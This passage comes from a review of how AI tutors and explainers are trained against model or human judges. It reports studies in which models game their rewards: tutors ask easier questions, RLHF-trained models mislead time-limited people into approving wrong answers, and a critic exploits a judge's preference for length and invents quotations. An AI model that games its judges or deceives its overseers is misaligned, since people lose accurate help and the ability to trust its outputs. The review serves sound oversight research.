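A moderate penalty gave the best compromise, although the results don't change smoothly with the penalty, and differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance. A separate scoring model that wasn't used in training also rated the tutor with a penalty of 0.75 much higher than the untrained one (3.9 against −0.2), so the improvement wasn't limited to the judge used in training. But Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used the same simulated student in training and testing, and did not test the tutor with real students.

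Petukhova and colleagues later used GPT-5 to check tutors' replies for factual errors. Among the tutors was one from this project, and only 39.8% of its replies passed. The pass rate was 33.4% when the student had made a mistake. They did not test the same tutor before training, so training may not have caused the errors. The reward may still have missed such errors, because it had no separate term for accuracy and a simulated student that knows some maths can solve a problem despite a false statement by its tutor.

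### Tutors rewarded for the next answer

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, rewarded individual replies. At each point in a conversation, they collected possible replies from human tutors and three language models, and scored each one as follows:

$$\text{score} = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)\,q$$

Here $y$ is the probability that the student's next answer will be correct, as predicted by a model of the student, and $q$ is GPT-4o's rating of the reply on a teaching rubric, rescaled to 0–1. The researchers weighted the two equally and trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the higher-scoring reply in each pair.

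The trained tutor, a small model, gave replies with a predicted success rate of 65%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o's and 45% for the human tutors'. On the other half of the reward, the rubric score for teaching, it scored almost the same as GPT-4o (9.37 and 9.40 out of 10), while the human tutors averaged 6.97.

In one example, a student was working out the profit on strawberries bought for $50 a dozen and sold for $30 per half dozen. GPT-4o worked out the profit per half dozen and told the student to recalculate the total, which gave a predicted success rate of 59%. The trained tutor asked what 50 divided by 2 was, which gave a rate of 84%. This may be good teaching, since the student needed that step, but the tutor also raised its reward by asking an easier question. Scarlatos and colleagues say that the tutor's questions usually required more than simple arithmetic, but a higher reward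 can still come from either more learning or an easier task.

The student model also learned to predict the answers of students simulated by GPT-3.5 in the original conversations, not those of real students. When two university students ranked replies by how likely they were to lead to a correct answer, their rankings barely agreed with each other (Kendall's tau of 0.06) or with the student model's (0.08). On average, the two students ranked the trained tutor's replies best and gave them higher rubric scores than GPT-4o's (8.55 against 8.07). But with so little agreement, their judgments provide little evidence that the student model was right about individual replies.

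A reply that leads to a correct next answer can still be a poor step in a longer lesson. If the tutor does all the difficult work and leaves only the arithmetic, the student will often answer correctly but may be unable to start the next problem. *Beyond Pedagogical Principles*, a 2026 paper by Xin Shi and colleagues, therefore adds a reward for a reply's effect on the rest of the conversation, estimated by simulating how the conversation might continue. Adak and colleagues cite its finding that high scores for single replies do not guarantee an effective conversation.

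Rewards for whole conversations fit the purpose of tutoring better than rewards for single replies, but they are harder to learn from. If a student succeeds after 12 replies, it is hard to tell which of them helped. Adak and colleagues describe a trade-off in which scores for each reply are easy to learn from but also easy to exploit, while later outcomes are noisy and usually depend on a simulated student. If that student learns from nearly any feedback, simulating more of the conversation won't help identify good explanations.

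### Rewards made of several ratings

Some AI tutors are trained on ratings of teaching quality. In *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026), a judge reads the whole conversation and gives one point for each of five qualities, including stimulating curiosity and adapting to the learner. A tutor can earn all five points even if the student answers no test questions.

*PEARL* (2026) warns that if a tutor trains on the plain average of several ratings, those that vary most can dominate. For example, if nearly every conversation gets 4 out of 5 for guidance but anywhere from 1 to 5 for warmth, the tutor can raise its reward mostly by being warmer. *PEARL* puts the ratings on comparable scales before combining them. This gives guidance more influence, but if the small differences in its ratings are mostly noise, the tutor will learn from that noise.

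### Training with people as the judges

Using people instead of a model judge does not remove the problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied models trained to give answers that people would approve. People with limited time checked the models' answers to reading questions and programming problems. Training had made the models more convincing but no more accurate, and people approved more of their wrong answers.

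Another study from 2024, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried to train models to write maths solutions that people can check. One model was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced a smaller model, and another for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The smaller model kept learning from the right answers to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. As training went on, people with limited time checked the solutions meant to be helpful more accurately, although the models weren't trained on those people's judgments. But they checked the deceptive solutions less accurately. The same kind of training can therefore produce clearer explanations or more effective deception, depending on what it rewards.

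Debate adds an opponent that is rewarded for exposing errors. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training models to debate raised a model judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a single consultant to convince the judge did not improve it. This left open whether an opponent could also keep a model from exploiting its judge during long training.

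### Training with a critic

Kenton and colleagues tested this by adding a critic to their maths experiment. The critic was the same model as the solver, given different instructions, and both improved during training. After reading the solution and the criticism, the judge gave eight separate verdicts. If six favoured the solver, the solver got a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

A critic kept the judge's ability to recognise correct answers roughly constant for much longer. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. So the critic recovered about 45% of what the solver lost by training on a judge's verdicts. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it is less certain than their statistics imply, because they treated several solutions to one problem as independent.

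More importantly, accuracy with a critic stayed near its peak as training continued. Without one, developers would have to stop training at the right moment, which they can't identify without the correct answers. The critic also clearly helped when the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Letting the solver reply to the critic then made up for much of the judge's weakness.

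Debaters trained against a weaker judge can also learn to exploit it. In early trials by Kenton and colleagues, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. They prevented this by limiting criticisms to 50 to 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limit, the critic learned to quibble over a problem's wording, and with the weakened judge it invented quotations. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it was rewarded only when the judge rejected the solution.

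In a further experiment, the researchers used the correct answers to reward the critic. The critic learned to recognise wrong solutions fairly well, but it was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth. What the critic learned is useful only if the judge can act on it, and the judge never improved in these experiments.

The results concern the correctness of final answers in maths. Nobody tested whether people learned more from the solutions. Carro and colleagues found that people and models can respond differently to the same debate, so a debate that keeps a model judge accurate may not keep a person accurate.

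### Comparing the remedies

The evidence for separate outcome rewards is strongest when the outcome is easy to check. Training on correct answers gave the highest accuracy in the maths experiment, and a reward for solved problems made tutors much more helpful to a simulated student. But outcome rewards can also go wrong, as with the tutor that gave away answers, so they should at least be based on success on new problems. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues leave tests of lasting, transferable learning to future work.

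Independent judges have been more useful for detecting reward hacking than for preventing it. A judge that plays no part in training can reveal that a tutor has only adapted to the training judge, so it is reassuring that a different model also found fewer leaked answers in the tutoring experiment. The researchers also required several favourable verdicts during training, but they didn't compare this with requiring only one, so its benefit is unknown. Changing the format of the judgment is not a safeguard. When Kenton and colleagues had the judge choose between two solutions instead of assessing one, the solver exploited the judge even faster.

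Tests on people would provide the most direct evidence, but these experiments include very few. In *TACT* (2026), 50 people practised English with a tutor trained on a taxonomy of teaching behaviours, and with other tutors for comparison. They rated its encouragement 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale, but its support for correcting their own mistakes only 0.20 points higher. These are still ratings, and a tutor can learn to earn higher ratings from people, as well as from models, without necessarily teaching better. The high-school trial of AI-chosen practice problems is better evidence because it measured exam results. However, that system used reinforcement learning to choose the problems, so the trial doesn't show that training improved its explanations.

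People can't replace simulated students throughout training. One pass through the 10,000 problems used by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, with eight conversations per problem, takes 80,000 conversations. At 15 minutes each, people would have to spend 20,000 hours on them. Developers could instead pause training occasionally and randomly assign people to the current explainer, an earlier version or no explainer. If the judge's scores have risen since the last test but people's accuracy hasn't, the scores are no longer a useful reward.

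Such tests would miss small declines. If individual test scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, reliably detecting a 5-point difference between two versions takes about 250 people per version. Each test also needs new people and new questions that are kept out of training, because the explainer could otherwise learn to prepare people for that particular test.
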